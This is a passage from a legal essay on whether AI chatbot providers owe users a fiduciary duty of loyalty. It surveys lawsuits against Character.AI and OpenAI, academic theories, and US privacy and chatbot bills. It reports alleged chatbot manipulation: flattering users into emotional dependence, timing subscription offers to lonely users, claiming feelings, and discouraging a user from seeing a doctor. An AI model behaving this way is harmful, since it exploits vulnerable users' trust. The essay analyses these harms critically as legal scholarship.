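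Her allegations never reached a jury, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Eric Goldman, a law professor skeptical of such suits, warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

### What later plaintiffs have pleaded

Many of the later suits are against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court grouped some of them under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in one of them allege negligent design, unfair competition and a failure to warn users about psychological dependency. Three more suits followed in October 2026. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists their claims as product liability,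 negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter, wrongful death and encouragement of suicide. The list does not include breach of fiduciary duty, and no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot provider is a fiduciary.

Some plaintiffs were not the users. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a woman who had reported a ChatGPT user to OpenAI and says the company owed her, as a foreseeable victim, reasonable care in deciding whether to let him keep using ChatGPT. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A fiduciary duty would do little to help these plaintiffs, since the provider would owe it to the user. It might even give the provider a reason to keep the user's confidences when it ought to warn someone.

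Bereaved families have good reason to prefer a negligence claim to a fiduciary one. Their loss is obvious, and in a state like Florida they only need to show a foreseeable risk that the company could control. For a fiduciary claim, they would have to prove that the company had undertaken to act loyally, and they don't need the claim's main advantage, a remedy without proof of loss. That remedy would be more useful to a user steered into renewing a subscription, but few lawyers would take such a small case unless they could combine it with many others.

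Several complaints nevertheless describe the kind of trust that fiduciary law protects. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that a user named Scott uploaded X-rays and laboratory results to ChatGPT, which diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan and convinced him that he did not need a doctor. The complaint calls this practicing medicine without a license and says ChatGPT cultivated "a dangerous reliance". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that a man called the chatbot his "bestie" and that it promised to be with him "forever and always". A court could treat such facts as evidence of a fiduciary relationship if it accepted that a chatbot's words can bind its provider.

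### Marks on trust that the product invites

William Marks thinks courts should accept this. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026), he argues that the information fiduciary proposal failed because digital platforms lack three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and user vulnerability that comes from trust. A client who hires a lawyer to handle a divorce leaves many of the decisions to her and suffers if she is disloyal, but someone who posts holiday photographs on Facebook has no such relationship with the platform. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and Marks argues that these systems cultivate all three.

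Marks would have courts examine how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. His most original claim is that the system can create the duty by itself through what it tells the user. Unlike a car, a chatbot can tell users that it is on their side, and Marks would hold the company that deployed it responsible for the resulting trust.

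That responsibility would cover only the role the system took on. A company that offers a "doctor bot" does not become a doctor, and users may reasonably expect less of the bot than of a physician. Within that role, the duty of loyalty would bar self-dealing, kickbacks and exploitation of a user's emotional reliance. The company would also owe care suited to what the system can do, and could not sell or disclose confidences without authorization.

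Balkin has moved in a similar direction, proposing with Ian Ayres that the law hold AI systems to objective standards, including fiduciary standards when they perform fiduciary functions. Marks replies that this leaves open when a system is performing such a function, which a court would have to decide first.

Marks believes that courts need no new legislation to find a fiduciary duty, because they have long identified fiduciary relationships from the facts of a case. He is right that courts can do this, and Scott's alleged reliance on ChatGPT's medical advice suits that approach well. But a trial judge may still hesitate, because the first plaintiff to call a chatbot provider a fiduciary will have only analogies to offer, and Conway gave no weight to a theory of control offered without precedent.

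### Lange on undertaking through design

The UK Supreme Court held that a car dealer was not a fiduciary because he had never undertaken to be loyal. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that AI providers do undertake to be loyal. He starts from providers' control over things that matter to users, such as their mental health and time, and from users' inability to protect themselves. He adds that users come to rely on the provider's judgment as they confide more and customize the system.

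Lange accepts that power over someone is not enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers have it over their workers without being fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also give the undertaking, and he thinks a provider does so through design. It builds a system that expresses attention, constancy and concern, and so invites users in every conversation to rely on it.

He lists three signs of how strong the undertaking is:

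- what the provider built the system for, since a companion or a source of sensitive advice invites more reliance than a tool for a single session
- how much disclosure and personalization the system invites
- how continuous and how long the use is that the provider designed it for

Once an undertaking exists, the provider owes loyalty, care, candor and good faith. Lange defines good faith as the provider using its power over the system only for purposes consistent with the relationship. Stronger signs of an undertaking make each duty more demanding.

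The second and third signs, depth and duration, show how much a user could lose, but they are weak evidence of a promise. An email service may hold twenty years of private letters and expect its customers to return every day without having promised to put them first. A court looking for an undertaking would have to rely mostly on the first sign and on the concern the system expresses for the user.

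Lange also doesn't claim that users could win in court today. His proposals concern how companies should organize themselves, and he sets individual legal remedies aside. His account of the undertaking could still help a plaintiff who used Marks's theory, because it explains how a company can make a commitment that no employee stated.

### A therapist, a lover and an assistant

A chatbot that presents itself as a therapist is the easiest case for both of them. Its purpose is to help with the user's mental health, and the user confides in it for that help and lets it decide what advice to give. It also meets Lange's first two signs, and the third if it is designed for regular sessions. Garcia alleged that characters labeled "Psychologist" or "Therapist" were among those Character.AI recommended most often, and that some were described as experts in particular treatments.

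Even here, a plaintiff would have to show what the user believed. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell thought his therapist character was licensed. That omission did not defeat her deceptive practices claim, which could rest on the characters' humanlike design. But a fiduciary claim based on professional trust would be weaker without evidence that the user believed the character's claim to be a professional.

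Lange's test is easier to meet than Marks's for a romantic character. All three signs are strong because the provider built the character for intimacy, it invites disclosure, and it is supposed to last. Users are also vulnerable through trust, since someone in love with a character is easy to exploit. Delegation is harder to find because Sewell did not ask the Daenerys character to manage or decide anything for him. Marks counts companions among the systems that cultivate delegation, and a court could say that users entrust the company with the relationship itself, including what the character remembers and how it behaves, but this stretches the meaning of delegation. A promise of love is also not obviously a promise to act in someone's interests, although marketing such as Replika's "Always on your side" comes close.

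The two theories treat general assistants differently. Lange thinks that an assistant someone has used for months, with custom instructions and a store of personal context, ordinarily shows all three signs. He would include tools that people use regularly for productivity, though he would ask less of their providers. Marks would look at how the assistant had presented itself. His spectrum runs from systems that companies deliberately market for roles fiduciaries usually fill to systems that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed.

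In the lawsuits, the assistant's role often changes over time. Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, says ChatGPT was a "resource tool" for more than two years before it drew him into delusions, according to Fortune (2025). NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a woman who used it to draft advertising copy. She alleges that it began flattering her into dependence after she asked it about autism at her therapist's suggestion. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents say it became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

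Marks's approach would probably be easier for a court to adopt in these cases, because the judge could find that a duty began when the assistant became a confidant, without making OpenAI a fiduciary for the earlier homework help. The company would object that it cannot tell when this happens. But in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the parents allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked their son's decline. If they are right, the company could have recognized the change at the time. Lange's approach gives providers more warning, because they know from the start how they have designed the product, but it would also impose fiduciary duties on companies whose users only want help with a spreadsheet.

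### Characters are fiction

A provider might argue that Daenerys Targaryen is fictional and her promises cannot bind a software company. This is a good argument against a claim based only on the character's words when the user is an adult who knows he is playing a game. It was weaker in this case because Garcia alleged that Sewell was too young to understand that the character was not real, and Conway let the deceptive practices claim proceed partly on that basis.

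The fiction also didn't extend to the subscription or the stored conversations on Character.AI. A guest who flirts with an actor at a murder-mystery dinner knows it is a performance, but he still expects the theater not to sell what he said about his marriage. A plaintiff could therefore concede that the character was fictional and base the claim on the company's marketing and its use of what the user confided.

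A similar objection is that software is a tool, and tools can't be loyal. Jacob Erickson of Vassar College replies in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) that the duty could rest on the companies that design and deploy the software. He adds that AI, unlike a hammer, can give advice on every part of a person's life and adapt to that person's psychology.

### Friends and fiduciary duties

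It would be odd for a companion app to owe its users more than a friend would, since these apps mostly imitate friends and the law does not usually treat friends as fiduciaries. Someone whose friend repeats a secret can end the friendship but rarely has a legal claim.

Ethan Leib, an American law professor, argued in 2009 that friendship can create fiduciary obligations. Lange draws on his argument because users open up to AI systems gradually, much as friends do. As friends confide more in each other, each depends more on the other's good judgment. On this view, friends may owe each other duties even though the law usually doesn't recognize them.

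A court could find that a provider owes a duty without agreeing with Leib. Human friends usually know each other's secrets and can hurt each other, which gives both a reason to behave. A companion app's user has no such power over the provider. The provider can also change the companion's personality overnight and charge a monthly fee for access to it, which is control no human friend has over your other friendships. These differences make the provider more like a paid professional than a friend, so a duty might arise here even if ordinary friends owe none.

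### Disclaimers and users who want entertainment

A provider can state in its terms of service that its chatbot is not a therapist and that it owes users no special duties. Marks thinks such boilerplate should not cancel a fiduciary duty, because the company would then benefit from users' trust while refusing the responsibility. Lange says fiduciary law typically recognizes an undertaking made through conduct even when the contract disclaims it.

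Disclaimers can still matter, because a beneficiary may consent to a conflict of interest and a clear notice affects what a user can reasonably expect. Their effect depends largely on where they appear and whether the chatbot contradicts them. If a user asks a "Therapist" character about medication, an immediate notice that no clinician is involved is useful to him, while a line in terms of service he never opened is not. Even a notice on the screen is less effective if the character then insists that it is a real person. Lange doubts that a warning at sign-up can deal with flattery, because users forget it or assume that the current conversation is an exception.

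Under Florida product law, as Conway explained, a user who does not read a product's warning label loses a failure-to-warn claim. Fiduciary law requires informed consent, so an unread warning would give the provider little protection. With minors, a provider may not be able to rely on its terms at all, because the law generally allows contracts made by children to be disaffirmed, and Garcia disaffirmed any contract her son had made.

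Many adults want a chatbot to play out a pirate adventure and have no interest in a loyal adviser. Under Marks's approach, most of them would have no claim, because they do not rely on the system in the way fiduciary law protects. Lange's test depends on the design of the product, so it could cover them too. Even then, loyalty to these users would require little of the provider. The pirate character would not have to give advice about sleep, and a ban on exploiting dependence would not restrict the company, because these users are not dependent on the system.

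The objection becomes serious if a court takes "best interests" to mean that the provider must supervise its users. To try to avoid this, Erickson would let a fiduciary assistant answer a question about vaping while mentioning the risks, and have it refuse only egregious requests. He admits that it will be hard to distinguish the harms the assistant should prevent from the risks it should let people take.

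### Which company owes the duty

Garcia also sued Google. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a chatbot model there, and that Google had refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which began buying computing services from Google in 2023. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model, and rehired both founders. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway allowed the claims against Google to proceed on the theories that it had supplied a component and had knowingly assisted the startup.

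Marks would place the fiduciary duty on the deployer, which in this case was Character.AI's maker. Lange would place it on whichever company controls the features that affect users, and if several companies do, they would share it. Under his test, providing computer chips would not make Google a fiduciary unless it also helped decide how the characters behaved, though a court might still hold it liable for knowingly helping another company breach a duty.

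The two approaches differ more when a small companion app company rents its model from a large AI company. The small company writes the character and sets the price, but the large company's training may determine how readily the character flatters. Under Marks's rule, the user would sue the small company. Lange would also hold the large company to a duty of loyalty in how it trains the model. Character.AI complicates this further because users write many of its characters. But Garcia alleged that these characters depend mainly on the company's programming, so Character.AI could not easily blame an anonymous user for a "licensed" therapist that the company hosted and recommended.

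The choice of who owes the duty also determines whether anyone is left to pay a user's claim. Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A user with a claim against only the deployer might have to wait alongside its other creditors. If the duty follows control, a buyer that keeps running the app will owe loyalty to its existing users from the day it takes over.

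## The duty of loyalty in general privacy bills: the Data Care Act and its successors

A legislature can impose a duty of loyalty on every company that handles personal data, without waiting for a court to find a fiduciary relationship in a chatbot's promises. American legislators have been trying to do this since 2018, but none of their bills has become law. The bills would have covered companion apps as one kind of online service among many, whereas newer bills in North Carolina and Virginia apply the duty to chatbots specifically.

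### Richards and Hartzog's two layers

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who would limit a company's loyalty to the extent of its users' exposure, have worked out in detail what such a law should contain. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, offer a model state statute with two layers. The first is a general ban. A company may not collect, process or transfer data in a way that conflicts with the best interests of the people who trust it, and it may not design or run its technology in such a way either. The second layer consists of stricter duties for situations where betrayal is most likely:

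- **Collection:** the company may take only the data it strictly needs to provide the service or to pursue a legitimate interest.
- **Personalization:** it may not target advertising disloyally, or base advertising on what people do across other companies' sites.
- **Gatekeeping:** it must keep data secure and bind anyone who receives it by contract.
- **Influencing:** it may not use unfair, deceptive or abusive design.

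A further duty, mediation, covers contact between users and matters less for an AI companion. The general ban is meant to cover disloyal conduct that the drafters did not foresee.

Under the model statute, a practice conflicts with users' best interests if it gives the company a disproportionate share of the benefits compared with the risk that users bear. (The essay states this test twice, and the second version adds "significantly" before "disproportionate", which could decide a close case.) The company may serve its own interests up to that point, so the test is much more lenient than trust law, under which the bakery owner was in breach as soon as she had a stake in the deal. But the model statute is stricter about consent, because users cannot approve a company's conflict of interest, whereas the grandson could have approved his trustee's. Richards and colleagues compare this to food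 safety law, which does not let customers agree to eat unsafe food.

How much loyalty a company owes depends on how long the relationship has lasted, how sensitive the data is, and how much the company controls what the user sees and can choose. In one example, Google does not have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, though a dental health app might. Neither may sell users' data to insurers who could use it against them. A company would owe a great deal of loyalty to someone who has confided in its AI companion every night for a year.

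Richards and Hartzog start from any relationship in which people expose themselves to a company, rather than from Balkin's comparison with the professions, so the differences between Facebook and a doctor weaken their case less than his. Their rules cover design as well as data, and would ban some of the targeted advertising that Balkin would allow. Their model statute also defines harm broadly to include emotional distress and manipulation. They added the word "loss" to cover outcomes that privacy law often misses, such as loneliness.

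### An offer on a Sunday night

Suppose Ruth has used the free version of a companion app for four months. One Sunday night, she types that she hasn't spoken to anyone since Friday. The provider's software labels the message "lonely" and shows her an offer reserved for such moments, a year of unlimited messages for $70. The companion adds that it would hate to leave her alone tonight. Ruth pays the usual price, which she can afford, and the terms are accurate. On Monday she feels foolish, and over the next few months she talks to the companion more and to her friends less.

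A rival app does not analyze what its users confess. Its companion tells every user who runs out of free messages that it would hate to leave them alone tonight, then shows the same offer.

Balkin's con-artist standard would forbid what Ruth's provider did, and the model statute probably would too. The provider chose the moment when she was least able to refuse, and she risked distress, manipulation and deeper loneliness, all of which count. The general ban covers design, so it could also apply to the rival.

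Ruth's provider would answer that she got a year of company at the normal price, so the benefits were not lopsided. A court would then have to weigh a subscription fee against a risk of loneliness, though the two have no common unit. It would judge this for a reasonable user, not for Ruth, so the provider would not have to know what was best for each customer. The specific ban on abusive design would give Ruth a firmer argument.

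The model statute also exempts small businesses. According to figures Claypool cites, the average companion app earns about $360,000 a year, so the exemption could leave out many of the companies that a companion law would most need to cover.

### The Data Care Act

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced the Data Care Act in December 2018. Its sponsors have defended it with Balkin's analogy to doctors and lawyers, adding bankers in *Murphy, Schatz, Senators Reintroduce Legislation to Help Protect People's Personal Data Online*, a press release from Senator Chris Murphy's office. *Klobuchar, Schatz, Senators Introduce Legislation to Protect Personal Data Online* (2018), from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office, summarizes the duty of loyalty as a ban on using identifying data "in ways that harm users".

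Under the *Data Care Act of 2021* (U.S. Congress, 2021), a provider breaches its duty of loyalty only if it uses identifying data, or data derived from it, to benefit itself to the user's detriment. The use must also be one that either "will result in reasonably foreseeable and material physical or financial harm" or "would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable end user".

The bill would cover Ruth's provider, because it applies to any online business that collects identifying data, even incidentally. The provider can link her message to her account, and the "lonely" label is data derived from the message. The provider used both the message and the label to time the offer, and gained $70. Whether this was to her detriment is arguable, since she received a service she likes.

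The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. Ruth suffered no physical harm. Paying $70 harmed her financially only if the subscription was worth less to her than that, and a court might not call the difference material. Her shame and growing isolation do not count as physical or financial harm, however foreseeable they were. If the same practice had led a user to self-harm, the physical threshold might apply, but the bill has no comparable provision for distress that does not lead to self-harm.

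The remaining test is whether the use is "highly offensive", a phrase American courts already use in privacy cases, where it is hard to satisfy. Many people would be disgusted that a company had listened for signs of loneliness in order to sell something, while others would compare it to a supermarket putting chocolate next to the checkout. The use must also be unexpected, so the provider could strengthen its case by announcing at sign-up that it tailors offers to users' moods. The bill does not let companies waive its protections by contract, but such an announcement changes what a reasonable user expects without waiving anything.

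So the clause covers emotional harm only indirectly. A regulator could win Ruth's case by showing that the use of her confession was offensive, whether or not it hurt her. But the same practice could make thousands of users miserable without breaching the duty if they had come to expect it.

The bill's definition of sensitive data includes mental health information and users' nonpublic communications, so it covers messages like Ruth's. However, the bill uses that definition only in its rules on data breaches. The provider would have to tell Ruth promptly if a hacker stole her confession, but the definition would not help her if the provider used the confession to sell her a subscription.

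Ruth could not sue under the bill either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and other state consumer protection officers would enforce it. If a company broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly, a state could seek the maximum FTC penalty multiplied by the number of days of violation or the number of users harmed, whichever was greater, so a practice that harmed many people slightly could become very expensive. The bill also leaves state privacy laws in place, which answers Pozen's complaint about the bargain proposed in *The Atlantic*.

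Schatz has reintroduced the bill several times. ProPublica's *Data Care Act of 2019* (2019) records no action on the 2019 version after the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *Data Care Act of 2021* (2021) lists the 2021 version as dead in the same committee. Another version followed in 2023.

The latest version, which has 13 sponsors, was introduced and sent to the Commerce Committee on December 18, 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Data Care Act of 2025* (2025). Garcia's lawsuit was more than a year old by then, but the summary on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket lists the same two thresholds and does not mention psychological harm. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

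### New York's data fiduciary

State senator Kevin Thomas introduced the New York Privacy Act in 2019 with a much bolder clause. DeMarco (2020) explained in *Implications of the Data Fiduciary Provision* that the bill went well beyond California's privacy law by making companies that collect personal data "data fiduciaries", which would have to act in consumers' best interests without regard to the companies' own interests. Tuch notes that both this bill and the Data Care Act are reputed to follow the information fiduciary model, but New York's clause requires more than Balkin's con-artist standard.

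Members of the State Assembly introduced *Assembly Bill A680*, a version with the same language, in January 2021 (New York State Senate, 2021). Under the bill, the duty to consumers would also have overridden any duty to shareholders, which would have settled Khan and Pozen's objection by statute.

Read literally, the clause is stricter than trust law, because a trustee may take reasonable pay, while a company that ignored its own interests could hardly charge for its service. But the company only has to act as a reasonable consumer would expect in the circumstances, and reasonable consumers expect to pay for apps. They probably don't expect an app to wait until they are loneliest, so Ruth would have a good argument.

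The bill also covers emotional harm. Companies must protect data against "privacy risks", which include anxiety, embarrassment, fear and "other demonstrable mental trauma". The list also includes effects that the company can foresee and the user cannot, if they influence how the user responds, and this describes the timed offer almost exactly.

Her provider would still have a defense, because the same section also repeats the Data Care Act's loyalty clause, including its thresholds. The drafters copied the clause so closely that it protects an "end user" from an "online service provider", two terms the New York bill never defines. The provider would argue that this specific clause governs, so disloyalty requires physical or financial harm or a highly offensive use. Ruth would reply that the duty to act in her best interests applies independently of that clause.

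*A New Privacy Front* (2020), published by CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, had objected to the original bill on similar grounds. It argued that the bill did not clearly define what businesses could do, so the courts would have to settle the question through extensive litigation. The industry had an obvious interest in defeating the bill, but it was right on this point.

Unlike the Data Care Act, this version would have let Ruth sue for an injunction or her actual damages, and a court could have awarded her attorney's fees if she won. The fees would have mattered more than the damages, which might have come to $70. The bill would also have barred companies, including her provider, from using personal data without express, documented consent.

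In May 2021 the sponsors rewrote the bill and dropped the data fiduciary. They kept a "duty of loyalty", which now named consumers' psychological interests. But if a company could foresee that a use of data would go against those interests, the duty required little more than warning the consumer before asking for consent.

This warning might have worked. The company needed consent for any use that the service did not require, and it had to ask for that consent in a dedicated prompt, in clear language and without a pre-checked box. Few people would agree to let an app detect when they were lonely to sell them a subscription, especially if they read in the same prompt that this might be bad for them. But if Ruth had tapped yes, the warning requirement would not have stopped the company. She could only have argued that the offer broke a separate ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices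 in processing data.

By 2023 the sponsors had removed the loyalty heading as well. LegiScan's *New York Privacy Act* (2023) relies on risk assessments, limits on data use, and a ban on interfaces that impair "user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". Companies may use data for their internal business operations if they have disclosed this, and a provider could try to fit the timed offer into that exception. The bill's statement of purpose no longer mentions a private right of action. This version passed the Senate and went to an Assembly committee in June 2024, further than the 2021 Assembly bill got, although one bill's history can't show that dropping loyalty was the reason.

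### A loyalty title without a loyalty rule

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 federal bill, also got further than the Data Care Act. It left committee with bipartisan support, though Congress never passed it. Schatz had urged its negotiators to include a duty of loyalty, and the bill's first title was called "Duty of Loyalty". But Richards and colleagues point out that this title contained narrower protections, such as limiting companies to the data they need (data minimization), and no general rule against conflicts of interest. They partly defend the name, since a company can show loyalty by collecting only what it needs to serve its customers.

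Data minimization still differs from loyalty because it depends on whether a company needs the data, while loyalty depends on whose interests the company serves with it. A companion app needs Ruth's confession to answer her, so the provider could collect it. Using it to time a sale is a separate purpose, which would have to be on the bill's list of permitted purposes. If the list covered marketing to a company's own users, the provider could use her confession this way, however cruel the timing. If it did not, the use would be unlawful even if Ruth was happy with her subscription.

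This approach helps users like Ruth because a rule based on necessity doesn't require anyone to prove harm, which avoids the argument over whether loneliness counts. The FTC, state attorneys general and, after a delay, individuals could have enforced the bill.

| Bill | When the loyalty duty applies | Harm required | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Care Act, 2021 text | The provider uses identifying data to the user's detriment | Physical or financial harm, or an unexpected and highly offensive use | FTC and states | Died in committee; sponsors reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025 |
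| New York Privacy Act, January 2021 | The company collects, sells or licenses personal data | Disputed: a best-interests rule beside the Data Care Act's thresholds | Attorney general and injured individuals | Sponsors rewrote it in May 2021 |
| New York Privacy Act, May 2021 | The company can foresee that a use goes against the consumer's interests | None has to occur; psychological interests count | Attorney general and injured individuals | Stayed in committee |
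| ADPPA, 2022 | The company collects or uses personal data | None for data minimization | FTC, states and, later, individuals | Left committee but did not pass |

New York legislators tried again in 2025. The Senate bill reached the Finance Committee that May but returned to the Internet and Technology Committee in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *New York Senate Bill S 3044* (2025). Its companion, *Assembly Bill A4947* (New York State Senate, 2025), went to committee in February 2025. A separate bill on the New York State Senate website has four sections under the heading "Duty of loyalty", though such a heading can mean little, as the ADPPA shows.

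### Data clauses and the way a chatbot talks

Most of these bills would be harder to apply to the rival app. Its companion says the same thing to everyone who runs out of free messages, so the provider has not used anyone's confession. The Data Care Act's loyalty clause covers only the use of data, so the rival could argue that the clause does not apply, even if the companion's words work best on the loneliest users. A provider that trained its companion to be agreeable for four hours a night could make a similar argument.

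A regulator could answer that a chatbot processes the user's messages to produce nearly every reply. When Ruth's companion read that she had seen nobody since Friday and said it would hate to leave her alone, it literally used her data. On this reading, a clause about data would cover much of what a companion says. It still would not cover a scripted line, and it would be hard to apply to a general tendency to flatter that the provider had trained into the model before Ruth signed up. The regulator would also have to show that a reply met the harm threshold, and few single replies would.

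New York's original clause looks more promising, because a duty to "act in the best interests of the consumer" is not expressly limited to data. But the clause appears in a bill about "the management and oversight of personal data", so a court would probably limit it to data. The later ban on manipulative interfaces is similarly limited to how companies obtain consent, process data and respond when people exercise their rights. It doesn't cover a chatbot's plea to keep chatting unless the plea draws on the user's data.

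Richards and Hartzog would avoid the problem by regulating design directly. Training a companion to plead with users is a design choice, whether or not it involves anyone's secrets. A federal proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, would also reach design, but through a duty of care. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, AI developers would have to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users in how they design and operate their systems. This could cover both apps if foreseeable harm includes emotional harm. But a provider would meet that duty if it could show that its subscriptions did users no harm, even if it chose the moment of sale because Ruth was lonely.

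## Chatbot loyalty bills in North Carolina and Virginia

North Carolina legislators have proposed a duty of loyalty that would cover both of Ruth's apps, the one that used her confession to time its offer and the rival that showed everyone the same plea. State senator Jim Burgin, a Republican, filed the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 624* (2025) in March 2025 and introduced a nearly identical bill, *Senate Bill 963* (2026), in May 2026. Neither has become law. In Virginia, Senator Tara Durant introduced a chatbot bill with a duty of loyalty in January 2026, but the version the Senate passed less than four weeks later did not include the duty.

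### North Carolina's general duty

S963 would forbid a "covered platform" from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". A company is a covered platform if its revenue exceeds $100,000 a year or it has more than 5,000 monthly US users for at least half the year. The average companion app earns more than three times the revenue threshold, so the bill would reach many small companies. A "trusting party" is any user who gives the company personal information. Users would not have to prove that they trusted the chatbot, so someone playing out a pirate adventure would qualify as easily as Ruth.

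The bill defines best interests as "those interests affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention" to the platform. Data includes what users confide, and attention includes the hours they spend. The bill doesn't define "labor", which might include conversations that help a company train its next model.

This definition identifies the interests a court should consider but provides no way to decide what serves them. If a man spends every evening with a fictional lover on an app, the attention he gives it affects his sleep, his marriage and his enjoyment of the evening. The bill contains no ranking of these interests and no rule on whether his own opinion is decisive.

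Ruth would still have a better case here than under the Data Care Act, because she would not have to meet that act's thresholds for harm or offensiveness. The rival could not defend itself by showing that it ignored her confession, because the ban covers design. But both companies would argue that selling a year of companionship at the usual price does not *significantly* conflict with anyone's interests. The bill has no test for when a conflict is significant, and no rule on whether a user can consent to a conflict.

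### The seven subsidiary duties

Both North Carolina bills then list seven narrower duties, the last four of which resemble Richards and Hartzog's scheme:

- **Emergencies:** the company must detect, respond to and report situations in which a user intends to harm themselves or someone else.
- **Emotional dependence:** it must detect and prevent a user's emotional dependence on the chatbot.
- **Identity:** it must make clear that the chatbot is artificial, and not mislead users about this.
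- **Influence:** it may not influence users toward results that are against their best interests.
- **Collection:** it may collect and store only the minimum information it needs for a legitimate purpose.
- **Personalization:** it must be loyal to users' best interests when it tailors content to them.
- **Gatekeeping:** it must avoid conflicts with users' best interests when it gives governments or other outsiders access to their data.

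Ruth's strongest argument might come from the influence duty, which does not require a *significant* conflict. She would still have to show that buying the subscription was against her interests, and the months when she talked less to her friends would help show that. The personalization duty fits the timed offer even more closely, because her provider tailored the offer to her loneliness. But that duty only requires the company to be loyal, so it adds little to the general ban.

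The emergency duty partly addresses the worry that loyalty would encourage a provider to keep a dangerous user's secrets. The company must report a user who intends to hurt someone else, even though that user may go to jail as a result. Calling this loyalty to the user is odd, and the bill does not specify who should receive the report.

The identity rules require a company to tell users that the chatbot is not human, "human-like" or sentient, that it cannot feel love or lust, and that it has no personal preferences. The same notice must say that the program is designed to mimic human conversation, which is in tension with saying it is not "human-like". Users must agree before they can chat. S624 would require the notice and agreement at the start of each session, and S963 would require them at the start of each "interaction", which it does not define. If every exchange of messages counts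 as an interaction, Ruth would have to click "I understand" before each reply.

A companion app could display this notice and then have its character tell Ruth that it would hate to leave her alone. The identity duty forbids misleading users about the chatbot's "non-human nature", so a court might treat a claim to have feelings as a breach. A romance app would then have to stop its characters from claiming feelings, which is a much bigger change than adding a notice.

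The dependence duty matters most for companion chatbots. It requires "reasonably effective systems", and the company must put the user's psychological well-being above its own interest in engagement or retention. This is the bill's clearest statement of whose interests come first. The duty applies to chatbots designed for social connection, emotional support, companionship or "extended conversation mimicking human interaction". The last category probably includes most general assistants. Their providers would therefore owe the duty from the start, whether or not they noticed when a conversation turned from a spreadsheet to the user's marriage.

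Some companions might also need a state license, because both bills require one for any chatbot that "deals substantially with health information", including information about a user's mental health. To keep the license, the company must demonstrate effectiveness in peer-reviewed, controlled trials and in a comparison with human experts. A company whose users talk to its app about depression every night could find this requirement harder to meet than the loyalty rules, especially if it sells friendship and claims no medical benefit. State inspectors could also examine a licensed chatbot's models and software, which would give them some of the design evidence that users can't see.

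### Duties written into the terms of service

Under S963, the duties between a company and its users "shall be established through a terms of service agreement". The agreement must set out the company's obligations in clear language, and it takes effect only once the user consents. Basing these duties on a contract could undermine the duty of loyalty. Balkin wanted fiduciary duties to apply in addition to the contract because a company can rewrite its own terms.

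Suppose Ruth's terms say that the company "may use conversations to offer plans suited to your mood". The company could argue that the terms set the extent of its loyalty and that she accepted them. Ruth would reply that the ban on conflicted design is unconditional and that the terms only have to describe it. Her reading is better, because the loyalty section says what a company "shall not" do and makes no exception for what users have agreed to, but the drafters should not have left room for the company's argument.

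S963 also bars waivers, but it protects only the rights and remedies "provided for in this section", and that section deals with enforcement. Ruth could not sign away her right to sue, but the clause does not clearly stop her from waiving the duties she would be suing over. The ban in S624 is weaker still, because it protects the rights in "this subsection", which contains nothing except the ban on waivers.

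Contracts with children raise a further problem, because a parent may disaffirm them, as Garcia did. If the contract creates the duty of loyalty, disaffirming it might also end the duty. The drafters could avoid all of this by stating that the duties apply whatever the terms say, and by extending the waiver ban to the whole chapter. Virginia's bill has such a ban.

### The House Bill 301 amendment and the bills' status

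North Carolina's senators have voted on these duties once, though only as part of a package. House Bill 301 would keep children under 14 off certain social media platforms and require parental consent for those aged 14 and 15. On June 10, 2026, Sydney Batch, the Senate's Democratic leader, tried to add S624's duties to it. Her twelve-page amendment, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), also contained provisions to extend the parental consent rule to 16- and 17-year-olds, ban chatbot therapy for minors, regulate paid influencers and set up a task force on AI in education. It corrected S624's reference to an undefined "online service provider" but kept the faulty waiver clause.

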